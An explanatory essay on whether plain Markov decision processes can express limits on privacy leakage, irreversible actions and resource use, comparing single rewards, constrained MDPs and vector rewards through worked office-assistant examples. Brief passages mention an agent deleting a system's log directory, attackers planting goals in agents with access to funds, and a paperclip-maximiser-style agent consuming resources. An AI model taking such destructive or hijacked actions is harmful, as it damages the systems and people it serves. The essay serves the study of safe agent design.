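# Why a Markov decision process has no built-in place for limits on privacy leakage, irreversible actions and resource use

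## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible on average. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Researchers now also use them to describe software agents that run on a large language model and act on a user's behalf. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that these agents need a way to represent operational risks such as privacy leakage, irreversible actions and resource overuse,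 but that traditional MDPs offer "no explicit mechanism to encode" them.

The sentence comes late in a survey of how security risks grow as agents gain autonomy. An agent that invents a file path may delete a file, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake produces a wrong sentence. Su and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an agent to free disk space by cleaning up logs, and the agent deletes the system's log directory and destabilises the machine. The failure results from a vague instruction and a bad plan, without any attack. They also warn that agents with live access to tools can retrieve sensitive data and expose it by accident, and that an attacker who plants a goal in an agent with access to funds may gain access to the money.

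The paper recommends replacing the plain MDP with the constrained MDP (CMDP), which adds cost functions alongside the reward and gives each cost a budget. Its proposed design, the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture (R2A2), is based on the CMDP. A world model predicts the outcome of each candidate action, an estimator assigns the prediction a reward and a risk, a filter blocks plans that look unsafe, and another module reviews past behaviour for contradictions and violations. To account for the budgets, the agent gives each cost a weight and takes the action with the highest estimated reward minus weighted estimated costs. Each weight rises when the estimated cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under.

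This is a slightly odd remedy for the stated complaint, because R2A2 still chooses each action by maximising one number, the reward minus the weighted costs. That number differs from an ordinary reward in that the weights change. The filter also looks much like the rule-based checks that Su and colleagues criticise in the same passage for offering no guarantees. They do claim that their own procedure converges, under standard conditions, to a policy that exceeds the budgets by at most a small margin. But they describe most of the costs in words (for instance, tool calls must stay within "predefined semantic and operational boundaries") and leave the numbers to whoever builds the agent.

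The survey gives neither a proof nor a citation for its sentence about MDPs, and the meaning of that sentence depends heavily on the word "explicit". Elsewhere in the survey, Su and colleagues go further. They call "reward-only" MDPs insufficient for agents of this kind and CMDPs "minimally sufficient", which implies that nothing simpler would do. Other works make similar claims. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) list an agent's goals, constraints and budgets (for tokens, delay, money or energy) separately, and they too treat safety as a constrained MDP. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a single reward cannot "cleanly" express several different constraints at once, and *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing such agents, gives a two-state example against finite penalties. "No explicit mechanism", "not cleanly" and "insufficient"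 are claims of very different strength, and a reader could accept the mildest while rejecting the strongest.

### The parts of the model, with an example

Suppose a software agent working as an office assistant must fetch some figures for a report. It can take a quick route, take a slow route or do nothing.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick route | 10 | 1 |
| Slow route | 4 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

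The owner sets a limit: the expected cost, meaning the average over many requests, must not exceed 0.2. Each request counts as one run.

A state describes the situation fully enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The example needs only one state, "a request has arrived". For a real assistant, the state would have to include the files on the disk, the messages in the inbox and much else. The actions are the three options in the table. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the example, every action ends the run.

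The reward R(s, a) is a single number for each pair of state and action, though some writers let it depend on the next state as well. It is a Markov reward if it does not depend on earlier history. For example, the quick route earns ten points whatever the assistant did yesterday. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their reasons include that Markov rewards are the norm in the field, and that rewards which may depend on whole histories are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

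A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Whether a policy may randomise affects what a limit allows. Abel and colleagues consider only policies that pick one fixed action per state. Under that rule, the assistant could never take the quick route, because always taking it has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2. If the assistant may randomise, it can take the quick route up to one time in five.

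The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of ten points two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy's score J(π) is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. An ordinary MDP ranks policies only by this score.

One more concept does much of the work in the theory. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

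ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on the relation between the two models, gives the short derivation that links it to the return. Write out the expectation, then collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

(1 − γ) J(π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) R(s, a)

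Expected return is therefore, up to a constant, the sum of the rewards weighted by the occupancies, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

The office example has one choice per run, so γ can be 0 and the occupancies are the probabilities of the three actions. Expected return is 10 times the probability of the quick route plus 4 times the probability of the slow one. Each percentage point shifted from the slow route to the quick one adds 0.06, however often the assistant already takes the quick route. But the owner welcomes an increase in quick-route use from 19 to 20 per cent and forbids an increase from 20 to 21. Much of the dispute is about whether an objective that is linear in these probabilities can substitute for that limit.

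All of this assumes that someone has written down a reward. Qi and colleagues note that the MDP framework applies mainly to agents that developers train with reinforcement learning. An assistant that works from a prompt alone does not maximise a stated reward, so an MDP is an outsider's description of its behaviour.

### Three meanings of "cannot encode"

At its weakest, "cannot encode" can be read as saying that the model has no component for a limit. This is true almost by inspection, since the components are states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) divides such a list into the environment and the objective specification, which is anything that ranks the policies available in that environment. A Markov reward with a discount factor is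 only one of the 17 kinds of objective specification the paper compares. On this division, the gap is in the customary objective, not in the description of the environment as states and actions.

An MDP does have a built-in place for some limits. In the definitions Szepesvári uses, the model specifies which actions are available in each state, so a designer can stop the assistant from ever running a certain delete command by leaving it off the list. This works for a flat ban on a recognisable action, but not for a limit on a total or an average. The lack of a built-in place for a limit is also weak evidence that an MDP cannot express it. A deadline has no such place, for example, but a designer can put a clock in the state and withhold the reward once time is up.

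A stronger claim is that no reward on the same states and actions yields the wanted ranking of policies. The office example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the owner ranks all policies within the limit by their expected reward and places every policy over the limit below them. Now compare these:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
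| Quick one time in ten, otherwise slow | 4.6 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Quick half the time, otherwise slow | 7 | 0.5 | No |

The owner ranks the one-in-ten policy first, always slow second and half-and-half third. Suppose a new reward gives x points for the quick route and y for the slow one. Putting one-in-ten above always slow requires x to be greater than y, but putting always slow above half-and-half requires y to be greater than x, so no pair of numbers produces the owner's ranking.

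In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that a ranking of this kind has no equivalent reward on the same states and actions, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets. Abel and colleagues had found earlier that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether one defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs. They also give algorithms that determine, in reasonable computing time, whether a given task in a given environment has such a reward, and return one if it does.

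These results depend on what the reward is required to do. If it only has to make one particular policy optimal, Skalse and Abate point out that a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. They set this easier test aside because a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. That seems a good reason when the agent has to learn across millions of states, but it is less compelling for a small problem that a planner can solve exactly. The guarantee also leaves out some problems with limits, because the best policy under a limit that applies in expectation may need to randomise.

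The strongest claim is that no reward can express these limits even after the designer enlarges the state, say by adding a record of the resources the agent has used so far. Enlarging the state is natural for agents with memory, and Su and colleagues themselves define a language-model agent's state as its current observation together with its memory. Some of the impossibility results no longer hold once the state is enlarged. One of them concerns an environment with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states. A Markov reward scores each state by itself. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, so the unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are optimal too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a study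 of when one reward can capture a goal, report that a simple construction of a richer state removes the difficulty.

Limits on an average are harder to handle. Each run of the office assistant has a cost of either 0 or 1, never 0.2. Whether its policy respects the limit depends on the distribution of costs across all runs, so no record the assistant could keep within a run would show it. The assistant also makes only one choice and has nothing to record before it, so the contradiction between x and y remains. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general argument. A reward that may depend on the entire history can represent any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the classical conditions for consistent choice under risk. A preference with a limit on an expected total can violate two of these axioms.

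The owner might instead want, for example, the assistant to take the quick route at most once in any week. If the week counts as a single run, each run either keeps to the limit or breaks it, and adding a tally to the state may be enough to encode the limit. The three meanings of "cannot encode" therefore have different answers, and the answer for the strongest depends on the kind of limit. The following sections test all three.

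### One cost, three risks

The cost column in the office example has no unit. A cost of 1 could mean a dollar spent, a client record exposed or a file destroyed, and the arithmetic would be the same. But the limit of 0.2 would allow an average of twenty cents per request if the column counts dollars, and an average of one exposed record or one destroyed file in every five requests if it counts records or files. Most owners would probably accept spending the twenty cents but not losing the files.

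Spending money, destroying files and exposing private information may differ in more than how much people mind them. The assistant can see how much it has spent, so it can include the remaining budget in its state. A destroyed file may be gone for good, so restraint in later runs cannot make up for the loss, and an average over runs may be the wrong quantity to limit. Exposure depends on what an observer can infer. Someone who knows the assistant's policy may learn something even from its choice of the slow route, so counting a fixed amount per action probably doesn't measure leakage at all.

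## The view that a single reward is enough

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward a conjecture that researchers call the reward hypothesis. As Bowling and colleagues quote it, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives. An owner who wants the office assistant to fetch figures without exposing client records presumably regards both fetching the figures and protecting the records as part of the goal. If Sutton is right, some reward already covers both, and the separate costs and budgets of a constrained MDP are at most a convenience.

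Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, distinguishes a loose reading of the reward hypothesis from a narrow one. The loose reading is advice that the field will move fastest if it concentrates on problems with one objective. The narrow reading is that one reward function suffices for any problem that anyone wants an agent to solve. Only the narrow reading conflicts with constrained MDPs, because a researcher could follow the advice and still put a budget constraint in a particular product.

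Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, make a different conjecture in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities could all arise in an agent that maximises one simple reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff about the hiding places. They warn in a footnote against confusing this conjecture with Sutton's hypothesis. Most of the paper has no direct bearing on limits, since an agent could have all these abilities and still exceed a limit on resource use.

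Some of Silver and colleagues' arguments do bear on these limits. They claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking attitudes. They add that a human can supply the reward, which allows for vague goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. An owner who could not specify a limit on exposure could still give a lower reward to runs that exposed too much. They also defend the single reward because it is general. A solution to the general problem also solves special cases, such as learning with several objectives, while a solution to one special case does not usually carry over to others.

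The best example for this view is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, shape, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all of these, and it also learned to play safe when ahead, although its reward contained no limit on risk. A single reward can therefore produce caution when recklessness would put that reward at risk. The office assistant, however, loses no reward for exposing a client's record unless someone has included a penalty for it.

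### Every limit has a price

A defender of the single reward can argue that the owner can always set a rate for trading harm against useful work, because even people who call a harm unacceptable run some risk of it. For example, an owner who forbids the exposure of client records still lets the assistant send e-mail, and any e-mail can go to the wrong address. If no benefit could outweigh any chance of exposure, the owner would have to switch the assistant off. The owner leaves it on, so there must be some rate at which they trade exposure against useful work.

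One judgement is enough to calculate it. Suppose the owner values a quick report without exposure at 10 and a slow report at 4, and is indifferent between a certain slow report and a quick one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a record. If x is the value of a run with an exposure, then

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × x = 4, so x = −5,990.

An assistant with this reward takes the quick route when the risk is below 1 in 1,000 and the slow route when the risk is higher. The reward therefore acts as a limit on risk, even though the model contains no budget.

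The argument depends on the owner having such a break-even point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a preference without one. Under its "Safety First" condition, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No single number can represent this preference, so the reward needs two parts. The agent compares the probability of safety first, and looks at expected return only when two options are equally safe.

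Few owners would want this once they saw that the assistant would have to idle for ever if idling were safer than the slow route by even one part in a trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that the approach suits only goals that nobody can trade off, and that such cases "may be less common in practice". They suggest it could be used to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, and an owner might more readily want that priority to be absolute. For an ordinary business, the price argument seems right that most limits that sound absolute are not.

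But a penalty and a limit behave differently when the stakes change. If the quick report becomes worth 100 points and nothing else changes, the assistant with the penalty of −5,990 will accept a risk of exposure of up to about 1.6 per cent, nearly sixteen times what it accepted before. A limit is supposed to hold however much reward the agent forgoes. Some owners would welcome the extra risk at the higher stakes, but others set a limit so that a larger reward would not loosen it.

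### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly what must be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The environment only determines which histories the agent can bring about, and is not part of the goal. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the prospect it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

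The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then amount to the following demands on the owner.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the owner prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an acceptable answer.
- Transitivity: an owner who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: take two coins of the same weight, one giving A on heads and the other giving B on heads, with the same prospect C on tails. The owner prefers the coin with A exactly when they prefer A to B.
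- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The 1 in 1,000 judgement about exposure was an instance of continuity, so the price argument takes this axiom for granted.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms have a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history so that the owner always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to work it out. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

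Write t for a single step, and t·A for the prospect A with that step in front. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same step in front of two prospects may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues express this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles:

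1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles give the owner A or B with equal probability, and the owner does not care which of them the extra step delays.

To see why this produces a Markov reward, let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step t by itself.

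Repeating this for each step gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount function represent it in this way. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from such a preference. Their discount may vary from step to step, whereas the ordinary MDP has one fixed γ. The varying discount lets one theorem cover runs that end, runs that go on for ever with discounting, and long-run averages.

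This theorem is the best formal support for the single-reward view. It covers every goal that meets its conditions, in any environment. The converse also holds, so the view excludes any goal that fails to meet them.

### Which axiom a limit breaks

The owner of the office assistant ranks policies within the limit of 0.2 by expected reward and places every policy over the limit below them. This example compares the slow and quick routes, first alone and then mixed with 90 per cent idling.

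| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Always quick | 10 | 1 | No |
| Slow one time in ten, otherwise idle | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Quick one time in ten, otherwise idle | 1.0 | 0.1 | Yes |

Always choosing the slow option ranks above always choosing the quick one, because always choosing the quick one exceeds the limit. When each is mixed with the same 90 per cent of idling, both are within the limit and the quick mixture earns more, so the ranking reverses. The independence axiom requires the ranking to stay the same. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs can violate the axiom.

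The same owner's preferences violate continuity. The owner prefers always choosing slow to always idling, and always idling to always choosing quick. Continuity requires some mixture of slow and quick to be exactly as good as idling. But a mixture with at most 20 per cent quick is within the limit and earns at least 4 points, so it is better than idling, while any mixture with more than 20 per cent quick is over the limit and therefore worse. No mixture is exactly as good as idling.

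A weekly limit has a milder problem. Suppose the assistant may take the quick route once a week, each week is one run, and a breach loses a large but finite number of points. The owner can rank whole weeks by expected utility, so the four classical axioms hold, but temporal γ-indifference fails. At the start of the week the owner prefers the quick route to the slow one, but once the assistant has used its allowance, the owner prefers the slow route. An earlier step has changed which future the owner prefers, which the axiom rules out for every value of γ(t) between 0 and 1. The two-state example from the discussion of "cannot encode" violates the same axiom, and both can be fixed with a state that records more of the past.

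### Whether the reversal is a mistake

Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it. Their theorem assumes that people can express all goals rationally. A defender of the single reward can give the same reply about the office owner, and treat the reversal as a confusion for the owner to sort out before anyone models it.

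Independence has strong intuitive appeal. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The owner's ranking looks even worse if the coin lands before the assistant acts. Before the flip, the owner wants the assistant to take the quick route if a weighted coin comes up "work". Once it has come up "work", the choice is between slow for certain and quick for certain, and the owner's ranking favours slow. The owner would then cancel the instruction they had just given, although nothing unforeseen had happened.

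A limit on an average can also be met by padding. A hundred quick routes in two hundred requests give an average cost of 0.5, well over the limit. Adding eight hundred requests on which the assistant idles lowers the average to 0.1, within the limit, but if each quick route exposes a record, the same number of clients are harmed. Shakerinava and colleagues point to a related drawback in the theory. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, while a constrained MDP may require randomising, and its best policy may depend on where runs start. They trace the difference to the violation of independence, since their Safety First preferences violate only continuity and keep the simpler policies.

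*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports the owner's side. It lists the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas, partly because the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals such as those in the Allais paradox. In a common version of the paradox, many people prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both options carry the same added chance of winning nothing. The reversal in the office example follows the same pattern. Silver and colleagues are right that a reward can represent some risk-averse attitudes, such as valuing the second thousand pounds less than the first, but expected utility cannot reproduce the Allais pattern.

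A better answer for defenders of limits is that a limit can come from a duty or a licence rather than a taste. Suppose the limit of 0.2 comes from a contract with a client. The owner prefers the quick route to the slow one, by 10 points to 4, whether alone or mixed with idling, so the owner's preferences satisfy independence. Only the permission changes between the two comparisons, because the contract allows the quick route one time in ten but not every time. An owner who keeps to the contract is not mistaken about what they like. It is also not up to the owner to decide how much reward would justify exceeding the limit, because the client sets the limit.

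A defender of the single reward can accept all this and treat the contract as separate from the goal. The contract then restricts which policies the owner can choose, much as the environment restricts which histories the agent can bring about. This preserves Sutton's hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it concedes much of what Su and colleagues asked for, because the limit still needs a place in the model. An MDP can exclude an action by removing it from the list of available actions, but it has no comparable way to impose a limit on an average.

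When owners and clients enforce a contract, their auditor sees the actual count for the year, never an expected cost. A year of requests is one long history, so a contract that caps the count resembles the weekly limit, which breaks only the fifth axiom and which adding a tally to the state can fix. A cap on a true expectation, which no reward can express, may be rarer in practice than in theory.

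### Several rewards instead of one

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept reward maximisation but argue that the reward should be a vector, with one entry for each objective. They concede that a single number could give rise to learning and imitation, but think it is not enough for social life and the full use of language, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also point out that animals have separate drives on different time scales, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days.

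Their most relevant argument for limits is that no set of weights in a weighted sum can select certain compromises. If the office example also had a medium route, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.5, and the owner wanted one fixed route with a cost of at most 0.5, the medium route would be the best choice. If the assistant instead maximises reward minus w points per unit of cost, medium scores 6 − 0.5w, slow scores 4 and quick scores 10 − w. Medium beats slow only if w is below 4, and beats quick only if w is above 8, so no value of w makes the assistant choose medium.

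The example is weaker evidence against a single reward than it looks. If the assistant may randomise, choosing between the slow and quick routes with a fair coin earns 7 points at the same average cost as the medium route, so the owner no longer needs that route. However, as with the medium route, no weight makes the coin flip score higher than both the slow and quick routes. A designer could also assign 100 points to the medium route directly, but would have to know the right answer already, and an objective is usually meant to let the agent find it.

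Vamplew and colleagues also answer the generality argument by saying that methods for vector rewards are the more general ones. A single number is a vector with one entry, so these methods also solve single-reward problems, while the reverse does not hold. This is correct, but the extra generality is useful only to someone whose goal needs it.

Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument is more practical. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. They offer this as a path to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They also give a more everyday example, in which software that trades a household's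 electricity should not submit bluff bids, even when bluffing would raise its reward.

A defender of the single reward would say that these designers chose a bad reward and should subtract points for the harm. Vamplew and colleagues reply that nobody is likely to get such a reward right on the first try. Priorities change, and the engineers who set the numbers are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for the system in use. With separate entries, a reviewer can see which trade-off the agent made and adjust it. An agent can also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and defer to a human, for example when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Vamplew and colleagues argue for these advantages without measuring them. They would matter just as much if a perfect single reward existed, because the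 designer would still have to find it.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as a problem about languages. In their terms, a reward of 7 is only syntax, and its meaning is the order in which it places policies. Doubling every reward in the office example changes the syntax but not the meaning. The question about limits is then whether the language of Markov rewards can express the owner's ordering of policies. Abel and Ho list constrained goals and lexicographic goals (ranked priorities of the Safety First kind) among the languages that can express more than Markov reward. Abel also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

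They also explain why the field starts from rewards. Standard planning methods handle Markov rewards efficiently, and researchers have arguably chosen their assumptions to preserve that efficiency. But goals also have to combine. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner combines "run the Boston marathon" with "avoid injury" into a new goal, which leads to practice runs that lengthen only gradually. The office owner's wish also combines two goals, and a weighted sum and a budget are two different rules for combining them. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy, so their framework does not settle whether the owner should give up the limit or the independence axiom.

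## The view that limits need their own place in the model

If the owner keeps the limit even if it violates the independence axiom, the most direct way to express it is a constrained MDP (CMDP), which leaves the reward unchanged and states the limit separately. Few people would deny that this is convenient. The stronger view is that limits need a separate place in the model because no choice of reward could have the same effect. Several theorems support this view, but they prove something narrower than the claim that an ordinary MDP is insufficient.

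### What a constrained MDP adds

A CMDP consists of an ordinary MDP, one or more cost functions C₁, C₂, … and a budget d₁, d₂, … for each of them. Like the reward, a cost function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. For the office assistant, one cost function might count the dollars it spends and another the files it destroys. The problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] over all policies,

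subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. Only feasible policies are compared on expected return, so an infeasible policy cannot be the solution however much reward it would earn. If no policy is feasible, the problem has no solution.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with introducing the model, although Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions results on constrained MDPs from 1994. Su and colleagues use the definition above for language-model agents. They like that it makes safety a formal constraint instead of an "ad hoc filter". The owner can tighten a budget from 0.2 to 0.1 without changing the reward, and an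 auditor can read the limit directly from the specification.

The definition has two weaknesses. It averages costs over runs, and it discounts them, so a late cost counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.9, destroying a file at the seventeenth step adds only 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185, to the total. An assistant that is certain to destroy one file at that step, and does no other harm, stays within a budget of 0.2. A budget of zero removes both weaknesses if costs are never negative, because the average can then be zero only if a run has no cost with probability one.

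### Solving the office example

An agent that may randomise has infinitely many policies to choose from, so a planner can't simply try them all. But expected return and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure ν, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. A planner can therefore treat the occupancies as the unknowns. The result is a linear program, a type of problem for which fast methods exist:

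maximise Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

- Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for every limit i,
- Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′) for every state s,
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s. The condition containing μ makes the occupancies match the environment by requiring the time the agent spends in a state to come from runs that start there or moves that lead there. Without this condition, the program could assign all the time to a high-reward state that the agent can hardly ever reach.

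The budget is multiplied by 1 − γ because the occupancies add up to one, whereas the costs in the definition add up over a whole run. This factor is easy to leave out, and Kushwaha and colleagues omit it from the budget line even though they define the occupancies as shares. With a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that followed their version would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

Once the planner has the occupancies, it finds the policy by division:

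π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σₐ′ ν(s, a′)

If the agent spends 10 per cent of its time in some state and 2 per cent of its time taking a certain action there, the policy takes that action on one in five visits to the state (2 divided by 10). Szepesvári uses the same division to prove that memory does not help. Dividing the occupancies of any policy in this way, however much of the past it consults, gives a policy that looks only at the current state but has the same occupancies, and therefore the same expected return and expected costs. An agent with a budget of this kind therefore never needs to know how much of the budget it has used, because the limit applies to an average instead of a total.

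The office example has one state and no future steps, so the program has only three unknowns. Write q, s and i for the probabilities of the quick route, the slow route and idling:

maximise 10q + 4s

subject to q ≤ 0.2, q + s + i = 1, and q, s, i ≥ 0

Idling is never worthwhile, because moving probability from idling to the slow route adds reward without bringing the assistant closer to the limit. With i = 0, the objective becomes 4 + 6q, which increases with q, so q should be as large as the limit allows. The assistant should therefore take the quick route 20 per cent of the time and the slow route 80 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 5.2. If it had to take the same route every time, its best option within the limit would be the slow route, which earns 4.

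Geometry explains why the answer is a mixture. The possible values of q, s and i form a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies: always quick, always slow and always idle. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so without the limit the best policy is always quick. The limit cuts off that corner and creates a new one, one fifth of the way along the edge from always slow to always quick, which is the solution. In a larger problem the triangle becomes a solid with many faces, but its original corners still correspond to deterministic policies, and each limit still cuts through it.

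With n limits, there is always a best policy that randomises its choice of action in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári takes from Altman's book. An assistant with separate limits on money, files and privacy would need to randomise in no more than three states, even if there were millions of states.

### When the best policy depends on where runs start

Szepesvári's example has two states, L and R. In R the agent can only stay, which earns one point on each of two scores. In L it can stay, which earns nothing on either score, or move right, which gains a point on the first score and loses a point on the second. The agent must maximise the first score while keeping the expected second score at zero or above. To keep the arithmetic simple, Szepesvári sets the discount factor to 0, so only the first step counts.

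Let β be the share of runs that start in L, and m the probability of moving right from there. Then

expected first score = βm + (1 − β),

expected second score = −βm + (1 − β).

The limit therefore requires m to be at most (1 − β)/β. Since the first score rises with m, the best policy has m equal to this bound, or to 1 if the bound is greater than 1.

| Share of runs starting in L | Best chance of moving right | Expected first score |
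|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

Runs that start in R do better on the second score than the limit requires, and the policy uses that margin to do worse on runs that start in L. The best action in L therefore depends on how often runs start elsewhere. This does not happen in an ordinary MDP, where one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

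Randomising also helps more here than in the office. When 80 per cent of runs start in L, the only deterministic policy within the limit is to stay put, which scores 0.2, half the best mixture's score. Szepesvári points out that allowing only deterministic policies can lower the score by as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. This happens when β is just above one half, because moving right every time then slightly exceeds the limit and the only deterministic alternative is never to move.

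The dependence on β is a practical problem for designers. If they tune the policy for a 60 per cent share, the agent moves right two times in three. If the share later rises to 80 per cent and nobody adjusts the policy, the expected second score drops to about −0.33. The agent then breaks the limit, even though its behaviour in each state is unchanged. The same could happen to the office assistant if the mix of requests changes between June and December.

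### Rankings that no single reward can match

None of this shows yet that a single reward would fail. Skalse and Abate consider an agent with several rewards and some rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. The rule can be almost anything. By their Theorem 1, if any Markov reward on the same states and actions produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards produces it too:

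R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

This narrows the search, because if no set of weights works, no other reward will either. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

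A rule called ConSat represents a limit by setting a threshold on one reward and maximising another. Policies below the threshold are ranked by the first reward alone, so one that falls just short ranks above one that falls far short. Policies that reach the threshold rank above all of these and are ordered by the second reward. In the office, the first reward is minus the cost, the threshold is −0.2, and the second reward is the usual one. Four policies are enough to show that no weights reproduce this ranking.

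| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick half the time, otherwise slow | 7 | 0.5 | No |
| Quick half the time, otherwise idle | 5 | 0.5 | No |
| Quick one time in ten, otherwise idle | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Slow one time in four, otherwise idle | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The two policies over the limit have the same cost, so they are equally good under ConSat. A weighted sum of reward and cost can score them equally only if the reward has zero weight. The two policies within the limit have the same reward, so they are also equally good under ConSat, but a weighted sum can score them equally only if the cost has zero weight. With both weights at zero, every policy gets the same score, so no weighted sum can reproduce the owner's ranking.

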